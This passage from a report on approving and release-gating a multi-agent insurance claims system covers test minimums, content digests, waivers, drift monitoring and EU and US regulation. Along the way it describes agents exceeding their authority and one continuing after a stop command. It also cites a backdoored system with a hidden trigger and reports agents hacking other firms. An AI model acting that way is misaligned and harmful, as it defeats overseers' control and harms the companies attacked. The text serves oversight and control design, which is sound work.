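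This is harder with several agents. A message can mislead another agent without containing an obviously malicious instruction, and Bensalem and colleagues leave that problem for future work. In the claims system, the coordinating agent can also send a claim back for reassessment, so its guarantee and the assessment agent's depend on each other. Dantas and colleagues call contracts between agents an open problem. The two multi-agent studies in their review avoided it by treating the whole system as one machine.

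Writing the promises down formally can also introduce errors. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but a proof about the wrong rule would still give false confidence. For now, the method suits the conventional software around the agents, such as the permits and payment limits. For the agents' judgement, the list of assumptions is useful mainly because the insurer can use it to decide what to test.

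### The verdict on two versions of the claims system

Suppose the insurer wants to process 2,000 claims a day and pay up to $5,000 on each without an employee's approval. Version 1 is the original design, with five agents and a monitor that runs on the same model as the assessment agent. Version 2 restricts access to each field of the claim record, requires a signed permit for every payment, and replaces the monitor with a safety agent that runs on a different model and can only pause claims.

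The insurer set the minimums before the tests. All the figures are invented.

| Result | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in which every necessary fact reaches the assessment agent | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Successful attempts to exceed an agent's authority | None | 5 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Agents' own serious errors that the monitor or safety agent catches | 80% | 40% | 85% |
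| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 75%, allowing for chance | 80 of 100 (71–87%) | 320 of 400 (76–84%) |
| Claims referred to employees each day | At most 72 | 120 | 180 |
| Agents still working after a stop | None | 1 of 15 | None |
| Wrong decisions on new claims after all checks | At most 0.5%, allowing for chance | 12 of 1,000 (up to 1.9%) | 1 of 1,000 (up to 0.47%) |

The insurer can approve a version, approve it with limits, or reject it. It approves a version that meets every minimum for the whole requested use. If a version meets every minimum only for a narrower use, and software can enforce the limits, the insurer approves it for that use alone. Otherwise, it rejects the version.

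**The insurer should reject version 1.** It scored 0.95 for communication, 0.95 for roles and 0.40 for monitoring, the same scores that passed when averaged. But agents exceeded their authority five times, the monitor missed most errors, and one agent kept working after a stop command. Limits wouldn't solve these problems. A lower maximum payment would make each theft smaller, but a thief could steal repeatedly, and processing fewer claims wouldn't make the shutdown work. The insurer doesn't need to test the reviewers further, because even a perfect result wouldn't change the verdict.

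**Version 2 qualifies for approval with limits.** It meets every minimum except the one for referrals. It sends employees the same 6% of claims as version 1, and its safety agent pauses another 3%, for a total of 180 a day. The extra referrals result from better monitoring, and the insurer can handle them by reducing the volume of claims.

The safety argument reveals a second weakness. Only about 10 of the 1,000 new claims involved a changed bank account, which is too few to test the riskiest claims. The insurer therefore requires an employee to confirm every changed account and approve the payment. It also limits the system to 600 claims a day, which produces about 54 ordinary referrals and 6 changed accounts. With 5 planted claims added, reviewers receive about 65 claims a day, which leaves some room for a busy day. The other 1,400 claims stay with the existing process.

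At this volume, an error rate of up to 0.47% means no more than about three wrong decisions a day. The approver must judge whether that is acceptable. The strongest objection is that the 1,000 claims came from months without a major storm. Until the insurer has tested the system on claims from such a storm, software should therefore return all new claims to the existing process whenever a storm causes a surge in claims.

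To approve version 2 for all 2,000 claims, the insurer would need enough reviewers to handle 180 referrals, 20 changed accounts and 5 planted claims a day. At ten minutes each, these would take about 34 hours a day and require six reviewers instead of two. The insurer could need fewer reviewers if it made the safety agent pause fewer valid claims, but it would then have to remeasure how many errors that agent catches.

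## Making the release process enforce the decision

The insurer has approved version 2 of its claims system for 600 claims a day, but so far the approval is only a document. An engineer could still put version 1 into production, or a version 2 that somebody edited after the tests. A release gate prevents this by blocking any release that doesn't meet its conditions.

### How the gate blocks a promotion

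An engineer first submits the architecture record and the behavioural configuration, which is all the code, model versions, instructions, tools, data retrieval and runtime settings that determine how the system behaves. For each item, software computes a content digest, a short code that changes whenever the item's contents change. It then computes one digest for the whole list, so even moving a comma in one agent's instructions changes the overall digest.

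The test environment loads exactly the items on that list, and the test software signs every result together with the overall digest. If the results meet the minimums, the approver signs an approval containing the same digest, the limit of 600 claims a day and an expiry date.

The gate then checks that the signatures are genuine, that the results and the approval carry the digest of the version awaiting promotion, that the approver had the authority to sign, and that the approval came after the results. If any check fails, the version is not promoted. If they all succeed, the gate issues a deployment credential that works for a few minutes and only for that digest. The gate's effectiveness depends on this temporary credential, because engineers who hold permanent production passwords can bypass the gate. After deployment, software recomputes the digest from the running system before the payment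 service accepts any request from it.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a similar procedure for an agent requesting to deploy software. The agent needs signed statements from the test system, the code review and a security scan. Each statement identifies its deployment request and soon expires, so the agent can't reuse evidence from an earlier deployment. The gate in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) can allow, block or quarantine an item, and it records every decision.

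A written release rule can be stricter than the gate that enforces it. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) covers the eight-agent system from Maiorano's trial and adds two layers of tests. Under the written rule, a version must pass all three layers to be promoted, but the release software enforces only one, and people read the reports from the other two before deciding. The insurer should therefore mark which of its thirteen criteria the software enforces. It also has to protect the gate's settings, since the choice of tests, the thresholds and the rollout policy are configuration too, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out. Anyone who can lower the monitoring minimum from 80% to 40% can release a much weaker monitor without changing the agents.

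### Who may refuse, and what a waiver can excuse

At the insurer, the system's owner, the finance manager, the head of fraud and the head of IT security could each have the power to block a version's promotion alone. The engineer who built the version must not approve it. A refusal should name the criterion the version fails, so the engineer knows what to fix and a manager can't dismiss it as general nervousness.

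Promoting a system can sometimes be reasonable even though one condition is unmet. Suppose the test of interrupted payments needs the bank's test service, and the bank has shut it down for a week. The insurer could grant a waiver, which is a recorded, temporary exception. The finance manager owns it, it applies to one digest, and it expires after ten days. During those days the payment agent has no access to the bank, and employees make the payments. When the waiver expires, software returns new claims to the existing process unless the system has passed the test.

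This waiver is acceptable because it removes the untested function. Waiving a failed test of authority would be different, because the insurer would knowingly release a system that can make forbidden payments. The insurer should list in advance the criteria that nobody may waive. It should also count renewals, because by the fourth one the waiver has in effect lowered the standard without anyone deciding to.

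### Whether the tested system is the one that runs

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) examines whether release records can show that an organisation deployed the system it tested. The study grew out of a case in which a pipeline with a gate and a test suite approved a release based on fourteen test records, all with an empty identity field. The only surviving identifier named a place in the production environment and was the same for two different releases. None of the pipeline's own checks detected the problem.

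Azarang considers a promotion justifiable if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What must be true | How the insurer could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact continuity | The deployed software package is the one the insurer tested. | An engineer rebuilds the package after the tests. |
| Behavioural continuity | The whole running configuration is the one the insurer tested. | The code stays the same, but the assessment agent gets another model. |
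| Evidence continuity | The test results come from that configuration. | The insurer reuses version 1's shutdown test for version 2. |
| Authority continuity | An entitled person approved that configuration for this use, after the tests. | The approver signs on Monday and the tests finish on Tuesday. |

The timing check catches approvals made too early to be based on the results, but it can't show whether the approver read them. Azarang found no platform or framework that performs this check.

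Production has to differ from testing in some ways, such as where the payment agent sends money, so a gate that required identical settings would block every promotion. Azarang therefore requires code, software libraries, instructions, tool interfaces, models and safety rules to match, but allows differences in the environment's name and in settings meant to vary between environments. The insurer should keep the list of permitted differences short and record the approved production values. Otherwise, somebody could redirect payments by editing a setting that the gate doesn't check.

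Azarang also rates release processes on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Level | What the process requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A person's approval, without evidence |
| 2 | A passed automated test whose result isn't tied to a digest |
| 3 | A passed test whose result is tied to a content digest |
| 4 | The same, plus an approval that refers to that digest |

Level 2 isn't necessarily safer than level 1, because a test and an approval protect against different failures. The insurer's gate is designed for level 4.

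Azarang read the documentation of 47 platforms to find out what such a gate can rely on. Twenty of them deliver ordinary software, and 27 host models or agents.

| Recorded by default | Software delivery (20) | Models and agents (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the software or model file | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a deployment, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Origin of the build, model or agent configuration | 0 | 11 |
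| Content-based identity of the full behavioural configuration | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms give the configuration a fixed version number by default. A version number is weaker than a digest because the things it refers to can change. On Google's Vertex AI, for example, a saved agent version can contain the addresses of files instead of their contents. On Vercel, a team's routing rules can switch the model without a new deployment.

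These results describe documentation, and a platform may record more or less than its manual says. Azarang worked alone and had Anthropic's Claude do the grading twice, with the second round blind to the first. For the model and agent platforms, Claude gave the same grade both times in 78 of 108 cases. Its grades for the full configuration differed on four of the 27 platforms, but in the blind round it found none that identified the full configuration by content by default. The finding could soon be outdated, since several groups are working on standards for such records.

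Azarang then compared the levels that 30 public GitHub projects declared for their releases with the projects' published records. Fifteen used tools that attach signed statements of origin to a release. All 15 declared level 3, which follows from how Azarang chose them. The records confirmed level 3 for five and showed level 2 for two. They were not enough to determine the level of the other eight, mostly because seven projects published only source code on GitHub and put the finished software elsewhere. Of the other 15, all popular projects, five declared level 1, six level 2 and four level 3. None of the 30 declared level 4.

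The two rounds of grading agreed on only 19 of the 30 actual levels, although both picked the same five successes. Azarang also changed a grading rule afterwards, which moved nine results to "undetermined". The projects release ordinary software, so the study can't show how well companies track the configuration of their agents. It does show that a declared check and the evidence for it can end up in different places with no link between them.

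The insurer will therefore have to build part of the record itself. According to Azarang, an ordinary digest of the software package is enough if the models are fixed, the instructions are stored with the code, the tools don't change and the agents retrieve nothing while running. The insurer can store its instructions and tool definitions with the code, but it rents its models and its policy wording changes, so it still needs the longer list.

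### Microsoft's advice on releasing what was tested

Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, a two-part guide from October 2026, has the same aim as Azarang's conditions. It covers Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosting agents, and draws on several customers' systems. Microsoft writes that promoting only the exact version a team tested was "simple to state and easy to miss".

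Foundry sends users to the latest version of an agent by default. Microsoft's technical documentation says a new version counts as a release unless somebody marks it as a draft, so a team that uploads a candidate for testing could expose customers to it immediately. The guide tells teams to pin the version that serves users before they create the candidate, record the candidate's exact version once, and never look up "latest" again after testing. It also treats each region as a separate release, assigns an owner to every setting that portal users, release software and security tools can all change, and requires a person to approve every release.

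Microsoft's guide relies on fixed version numbers, whereas Azarang wants digests. But version numbers in Foundry are local to each project, so version 2 in testing may differ from version 2 in production. Microsoft's add-on for managing agent releases therefore records a digest of the instructions and the identifier of the code revision. These are enough to detect an edited instruction, but they don't identify the model that runs.

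The customer can't leave the approval decision to the hosting platform either. Microsoft says managed hosting changes where the code runs, but the customer still has to supply evidence that the whole system behaves correctly.

### Which changes void an approval

An approval covers one digest and the conditions under which the insurer granted it. A change to either can void it.

| Change | What happens to the approval |
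|---|---|
| Code, model version, instructions, tools, permissions or runtime settings | It is void. The new version needs tests and its own approval. |
| Policy wording that the agents retrieve | It is void for claims under that policy until the system passes tests of the changed rules. |
| New claims and customer letters | It still holds, because the insurer approved the system for such data. |
| A repair shop connects an agent, or one of the two reviewers leaves | The digest stays the same, but a condition no longer holds. The owner must cut the volume or suspend the system. |
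| A provider alters a model without changing its name | It is void, but the insurer may not notice. |

The last case is hard to prevent. *Silent Updates* (2026) found no model provider that lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in the provider's published evaluation. Anthropic has documented fixed model identifiers since its Claude 4.6 generation, but a customer still has to trust the provider about which model each identifier runs. The insurer could run the same 50 old claims every night and investigate if the decisions differ, which would reveal a large change to the model but probably not a subtle one.

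Testing alone is a poor way to detect changes to an AI system. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) altered one part of a system at a time, such as its model, its instructions or the documents it retrieved. Fixed scoring rules accepted 88.6% of the altered systems' outputs and 97.6% of the original's. A language model judge accepted 94.1% and 99.7%. Many alterations left the tested answers correct, so a better judge of answers did not help detect them. One altered system made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary test but gave harmful outputs in 81% of cases that contained a hidden trigger.

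Comparing digests exposed all of these alterations, but it also flagged a harmless rewording of the instructions, so somebody has to judge which changes matter. It missed a change to the randomness setting, which was not on the list of recorded items, although a third of the outputs changed. The tasks were artificial and the systems ran on small models, so the percentages don't carry over to insurance claims, but digests there would also miss changes to any setting left off the list.

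### When only the instructions change

Under version 2's instructions, the coordinating agent must return a claim for reassessment whenever the customer's documents contradict the decision. A week after approval, the queue is long, so an employee adds "at most once" to that instruction. The code, build number and digest of the software package stay the same.

A gate that compares only the package lets this change through. Artifact continuity holds, but the running configuration isn't the one the insurer tested, the test results are for the old instructions, and the approver never saw the new ones. If 5% of the 600 daily claims need a second reassessment, the system now decides 30 claims a day with an unresolved contradiction in the file.

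The employee may not need a new deployment to change an agent. Anthropic warns in the developer guide for its hosted agents that anyone with a key to the workspace can change an agent's instructions with one request, and that there is no built-in approval step. Software that calls the agent by name without specifying a version uses the new instructions from its next session. Anthropic recommends that production software always request a specific version, and that changes to this version number go through the normal review.

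If the insurer does this, the employee's edit creates a new version that receives no claims. To use it, an engineer must submit it to the gate, which finds that the overall digest has changed and that there are no test results for the new one. Because the coordinating agent affects every claim, the insurer should repeat the tests of the whole system, especially those with contradictory documents. The tests may show that the queue problem has another cause, such as a safety agent that pauses too many valid claims.

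*Loop Engineering* (2026) reports this kind of invalidation in a real release process for coding agents. A review produced a new revision after testing, which invalidated the old test lock, approval and evidence, with no room to argue that the new revision was close enough to the old one. This single case shows that the rule can work in practice, but not how reliably.

### Systems that add agents while they run

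The coordinating agent may create up to ten extra assessment agents. If each new copy voided the approval, the insurer would need a new approval several times an hour. So the approval must cover a set of permitted changes as well as the starting design.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, provide a way to define that set. Their contract is a formal list of what agents may affect, which actions they may and may not take, how much they may use, and where they may send information. Software outside the agents checks every action against it. A change to the architecture is contract-preserving if it turns any safe architecture into another safe one. If G is the architecture and p the change, this means

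Safe(G) ⇒ Safe(p(G)).

The architecture then stays safe through any number of such changes, because each starts from the safe result of the one before. This is of little use until somebody defines "safe". David and colleagues also have to assume that no sequence of actions possible in a safe architecture breaks the contract, and they call the result a scheme of assumptions rather than a guarantee. In their worked model, "safe" means that every action passes through the checking software. Creating an assessment agent behind that software preserves the contract, but giving the new agent its own connection to the bank does not.

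The insurer can include the template for new agents and the limit of ten in the approved digest. But if each assessment agent could approve $1 million of payouts a day, ten extra copies would raise the daily total from $1 million to $11 million. David and colleagues count usage across the whole system, so a $1 million budget stays the same however many agents share it.

A change can invalidate the approval even if it preserves the contract. Replacing the assessment agent's model may leave every permission and budget intact, but the insurer's evidence about wrong decisions came from the old model. Even the permitted copies of the agent could all misread the same clause without breaking the contract. The insurer should therefore test the system with all ten copies running and allow only the changes it has tested.

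### Testing the gate with faulty candidates

If a release gate has never blocked anything, the team's work may have been good enough to pass, or the gate may be broken. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) proposes that every automatic check come with deliberately broken examples that it must reject. The approach also requires teams to write the test for a new capability before they build it, so that they can't fit the test to the result.

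Soni applied this to a system that can propose changes to itself. A program checked all 291 possible states of a simplified model and found none in which an action escaped the control software. Soni then broke the model so that an action could escape, and the program found the fault in four steps. Across all parts of the system, the checks rejected all 40 broken examples. In a trial with a real model, the gate accepted a change that raised accuracy from 20% to 70%. It rejected one that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy.

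Soni built the system, the checks and the broken examples, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded. The simplified models also leave out the language models' judgement. The method is still easy to adopt, because the insurer can make faulty candidates from version 2 in an afternoon.

| Faulty candidate | What the gate must do |
|---|---|
| One word of an agent's instructions changed after approval | Block it, because the digest differs |
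| Version 1's test results attached to version 2 | Block it, because the results name another digest |
| An approval signed before the tests finished | Block it, because of the order |
| An expired waiver, or an approver who has left the company | Block it, because nobody with authority permits it |
| A safety agent that catches only 40% of errors | Block it, because it misses the minimum |
| A runtime setting changed outside the recorded list | Block it. If the gate lets it through, the list is incomplete |
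| An unaltered, approved version 2 | Let it through |

The last row is needed because a gate that blocks everything would pass the other tests. The insurer should rerun all the tests whenever it changes the gate.

In Soni's system, software may tighten its own rules without a person, but only a person can loosen them. This is a sensible default for the gate's thresholds but riskier for the claims system itself, where a stricter rule can send more claims to reviewers who have no time for them. The insurer may want to allow an emergency restriction immediately, but it should then test the restricted system like any other new version.

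### Approval before release or checks on each action

Some researchers would rely mainly on checks made while the system runs. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* takes this position in its title, and David and colleagues give the best argument for it. Their proof that permitted actions stay within the contract assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, so it holds even if an attacker controls the agent. The proof does require that every action pass through the checking software and that the software describe the action correctly.

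They also show that inspecting a tool in advance cannot always establish whether it is safe. Suppose a tool runs an arbitrary program and performs a forbidden action if the program ever finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such a tool is safe could also tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Checking actions at runtime avoids the problem, because the software only has to recognise the forbidden action when the tool attempts it. Runtime checking matters most for agents that pick up new tools as they work. The insurer's tools are few and fixed, so its engineers can inspect them.

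The case for approval before release is that the rules permit many harmful actions, such as overpayments within a limit. Software can't detect a wrongful refusal without judging the claim, which is the task the insurer gave to the agents. David and colleagues likewise say their method can't enforce rules about the content of messages or the intent behind an action. But tests on past claims reveal a high rate of wrongful refusals before any customer loses money.

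The right control for each harm depends on whether software can recognise the bad action when it happens. Software can recognise a payment to an unapproved account, so the insurer should rely mainly on runtime checks, which cover every payment instead of a sample. It can't recognise a wrongful refusal, so there the insurer has to rely mainly on tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Runtime checks also depend on the release gate, because their rules are part of the behavioural configuration. At the gate, the insurer confirms that the $5,000 limit is in force and that nobody has set it to $50,000.

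### Drift that breaks no rule

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues that rule enforcement can't detect gradual drift away from the behaviour an organisation approved. Let τ be a record of everything the agents did, and let g(τ) be 1 if any action broke a rule and 0 otherwise. Let A₀ be the set of records that fit the approved behaviour. Suppose τ₁ is in A₀, τ₂ is not, and neither contains a forbidden action. Then

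g(τ₁) = g(τ₂) = 0,

and nobody who sees only g can tell them apart. In the claims system, τ₁ might be a month with 10% refusals and τ₂ a month with 30%, where every refusal is an action the assessment agent may take.

The proof assumes that each rule applies to a single action and that the approval includes some condition on the overall pattern of actions. If the insurer had approved all behaviour that breaks no single-action rule, g would identify A₀ exactly.

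Fernandez overstates his case when he writes that every practical enforcement system he knows of judges actions this way. The budgets of David and colleagues add up everything the agents have used so far, so the same action can be allowed at first and blocked later. Fernandez's own earlier checker for transfer requests also kept a history. A budget wouldn't detect a rising refusal rate, but a rule could. Fernandez concedes that the result no longer applies if the rules may compare current behaviour with a record of the approved behaviour. The argument therefore shows that the insurer needs such a comparison, but leaves open whether the enforcement software or a separate monitor makes it.

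The experiments add little support for the impossibility claim. The simulated agents could not have broken any rules as their behaviour drifted, because none of the actions available to them was forbidden. A test in the LangGraph framework used a simple program instead of a language model.

Fernandez measured drift by saving a summary of the agent's behaviour at approval and scoring later behaviour against it. In the LangGraph test, the score crossed the alarm threshold an average of 126 steps after the drift began. In one simulation, a detector that used the agent's recent history as its reference did worse over time. Its score peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 because the changed behaviour had become part of the reference.

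The insurer would have the same problem. At 600 claims a day it decides 3,000 in a working week, and at the approved refusal rate of 10% it would refuse about 300, give or take 32 by chance. Suppose the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week. That adds only six refusals each week, which nobody would notice. After ten weeks the rate is 12%, or 360 refusals, well outside the range the insurer expected at approval. The insurer therefore has to compare each week with the approved rate, because comparing it with the previous week would miss the rise. A higher rate doesn't prove that the agents are at fault, since customers may be sending in more claims that their policies don't cover. An employee has to read a sample of the refusals to find out.

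### Limited release, renewal and withdrawal

After approving a new version, the insurer should start with a canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of real claims and the old one handles the rest. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with replayed cases and a sandbox, moves to a canary release and independent review, and ends with wider use, with conditions for going back. In a multi-agent system, each claim must stay with one version of the whole system from start to finish. Otherwise, the old assessment agent may work from a record that the new intake agent filled in differently, and the insurer would be running a combination it never tested.

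A canary release of 60 claims a day produces 300 results in a working week. If the new version had doubled the rate of wrong decisions from 0.5% to 1%, the insurer would expect three errors instead of one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The canary can reveal crashes, long delays and large shifts in decisions, but it can't replace the tests before release.

Rollback must be quick, so the insurer keeps the previous version ready and its approval current. Soni's system can undo any adopted change in one step. The claims system can restore its old configuration just as quickly, but half-finished claims may contain fields that the old version can't process, so the insurer has to rehearse the rollback with such claims.

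An approval should also expire after a set period, even if nothing seems to have changed, because repair prices, fraud methods and customers' own use of agents keep changing. Six months might suit the claims system. Renewal requires testing on new claims, because engineers will have tuned the system against the old ones and made it good at those. Soni's gate also rejects a change that has passed only old tests. Software should warn the owner a month before the approval expires and, if nobody renews it in time, return incoming claims to the existing process.

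Some events should prompt action before the approval expires. Software can suspend the system automatically if an agent exceeds its authority, the running version's digest differs from the approved one, or the safety agent stops responding. The owner then decides whether to lift the suspension or withdraw the approval. Withdrawal cancels the system's credentials and adds its digest to a list of digests the gate always rejects, so nobody can redeploy that version from an old copy.

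Customers whose claims the system has already decided still need attention. If the words "at most once" had been in production for three days, the system would have decided about 90 claims with contradictory documents in the file. Because the log ties every decision to a digest, the insurer could list every claim decided in those three days and reopen those with contradictory documents without waiting for complaints.

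## What governments, standards bodies and auditors can require

So far the insurer has written the criteria, run the tests and signed the approval itself. None of the laws, guidance and schemes described here would require it to get government permission before releasing the claims system, but some would legally require it to test, keep records or supervise its agents. The most detailed advice on multi-agent systems is voluntary, and the binding laws contain little about how agents interact.

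### Guidance that nobody has to follow

IMDA's framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes it as a best-practice guide, so an insurer that ignores it breaks no law. Before release, IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as individually, to find out whether they start to compete and how one compromised agent affects the rest. If the people who approve an action can't be reached, the system should refuse it by default.

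The framework sets no pass marks. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of IT request on how bad an error would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For the next 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. Another company could use the same criteria, set different thresholds and still follow the framework. According to MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA is also developing guidelines for testing agentic applications, which may narrow these differences.

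The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have no power to enforce their advice either, but their advice is more specific about links between agents. They say agents should prove their identity to each other in every exchange, and a single log that no agent can write to should cover all their interactions. They suggest separate roles for agents that coordinate, agents that read and agents that act, with delegations that expire. They want organisations to test the system before release by attacking several agents at once, and to widen access in phases afterwards.

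One recommendation is to let several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and to add a person only when the stakes are high. Joint approval adds little protection if all the agents rely on the same claim record, because models tend to share errors.

The Singapore Consensus comes from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, including AI companies and government institutes. Two of the ten principles in its companion report on agents bear directly on approval. "Validated deployment" calls for criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing a system, and these become stricter as the agents gain autonomy or enter more sensitive work. "Multi-agent stability" means resistance to failures that arise from interaction between agents, and it requires deployers to test for these failures even if every agent has passed testing on its own. The principles are not binding, and the contributors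 count multi-agent systems among the areas where practice is least mature.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with help from the consultancy Capgemini, comes closest to a release procedure. An organisation writes an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile" for each use of an agent system, recording what the system may do, which actions need a checkpoint, how software enforces the limits, and who signed. Agents that work together share one profile.

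The system must then pass two gates before live use. The deployment owner and the risk owner approve the design at the first gate. At the second, they confirm that the controls work in production, the test results meet the thresholds and monitoring is on. The organisation again chooses these thresholds itself. Any expansion of the system's authority needs new evidence and new signatures.

The World Economic Forum doesn't let a coordinating agent delegate authority it doesn't have. The insurer's signed permits fit this rule if the authority they grant counts as the handler's, since the coordinating agent only carries the permits.

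### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system can fall into this class in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

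The EU AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category. The Polish newspaper article *Agent AI sam kupuje, rezerwuje i wysyła wiadomości. Kto odpowie za błąd?* (Dziennik.pl) attributes this to the EU's official AI Act Service Desk and adds that the European Commission calls its approach to agents preliminary. The duties depend on how the agents are used. Pricing life insurance can be high-risk, while handling home insurance claims is not on the Act's high-risk list. The insurer could therefore face strict duties when it uses the same five agents in one department and few when it uses them in another.

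An insurer that builds a high-risk system for its own use has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. It must manage risks throughout the system's life and test the system before use against measures and thresholds it set in advance. The system must log events automatically, and the people who supervise it must be able to override a result or stop the system. These duties resemble the criteria for monitoring and shutdown, and they apply before release. For most of the listed uses, however, the provider assesses its own compliance and no outside body checks the result.

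The EU AI Act has no specific rules for messages between agents, but its duties still apply when a task is split among several agents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a coordinating agent and the agents it directs as one high-risk system if together they work towards a high-risk decision. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that such guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still follow the guidelines.

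Researchers disagree about how well the duties fit agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. For instance, its accuracy requirement depends on each output being right or wrong, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and may have no single correct answer. The objection is weaker for insurance claims, because the policy often settles whether a refusal was right, but it would still apply to the order in which the insurer handles claims.

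*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes, more strictly, that a high-risk agent system cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. On this view, the provider should start by listing all the system's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The insurer's architecture record already contains most of this, though it lists the agents' permissions but not the people their decisions affect.

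InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, people who deal directly with an AI system must be told that it is AI at the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. This duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk. The intake agent must therefore identify itself as AI when it asks a customer for the date of loss.

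The EU has separate powers over the companies that make the most capable models, but these powers don't cover the systems that insurers build from them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU could demand access to these models from the same date. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, though lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

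### Rules for insurers and banks

Financial law may affect the claims system sooner than the AI Act. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most insurers and banks since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess and approve changes to their computer systems, including new versions of the claims system. For home insurance, DORA is therefore closer to a mandatory release gate than the AI Act is, although the insurer approves its own changes and DORA sets no test for how agents work together. DORA also regulates contracts with technology suppliers, which matters because the insurer rents its models.

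The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 on AI that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. It sets out what national supervisors should expect from insurers, including documentation and human oversight in proportion to the risk, but creates no new legal duties. In the United States, where the states regulate insurance, the regulators' association adopted a model bulletin in December 2023. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for AI used to support decisions such as those on claims, and may ask to see the documents. Many states have since issued versions of it.

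Contract and consumer law also apply. Dziennik.pl notes that an internal instruction forbidding an agent to do something may not protect the company against a third party if the agent was technically able to do it. The insurer therefore has a legal reason, as well as technical ones, to enforce its payment limit in software.

### Standards, promises and lawsuits in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can't order the insurer to do anything, but its general framework for AI risk recommends minimum performance levels and an explicit go/no-go decision before deployment. In 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents. It has asked companies for information on agent security, listing threats among several agents as a separate topic. It is also studying how to identify and authorise agents, and plans to publish security controls. Regulators and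 auditors could eventually build on this work, but NIST has not yet produced a test for approving a multi-agent system.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will examine companies that make models and chips, so the insurer gains at most some assurance about its suppliers.

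Governments can also act after an incident. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state alleges inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. A court can decide such a case without an agreed release test, because it can examine what the company knew and did. But a lawsuit can take years, and it begins only after someone has been harmed. Its main effect on other companies may come earlier, because an insurer that knows a court could read its test results and waivers has a reason to take a failed test seriously.

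### What a private certificate is worth

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance against harm caused by agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An accredited auditor reviews the applicant's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. Certification is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract.

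The company seeking the certificate pays for it, which gives the auditor a reason to keep that company happy. The startup gains business if many agents pass, but it would lose money if certified agents caused expensive claims, to the extent that it bears those losses instead of passing them to other insurers. The best evidence for the scheme would be that certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones. AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, so there has been little time to gather such evidence.

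The certificate would be most useful to the insurer when it buys an agent. If a vendor's fraud-check agent were certified, the insurer could skip some basic security tests. It would still have to test what happens when that agent reads a false date from the claim record, because the auditor examined the vendor's product and not the insurer's connections to it.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Communication | Roles | Monitoring | Release approval |
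|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Nobody | Test agents together | Duties for each team and supplier | Logs, alerts and audits of reviewers | Testing, then gradual release |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Nobody | Verified identities and a joint log | Separate roles, expiring delegation | Continuous, including internal steps | Low-risk tasks first, in phases |
| Singapore Consensus | Nobody | Test for failures from interaction | Duties for developers, deployers and platforms | Independent of the agents | Criteria for release, update and withdrawal |
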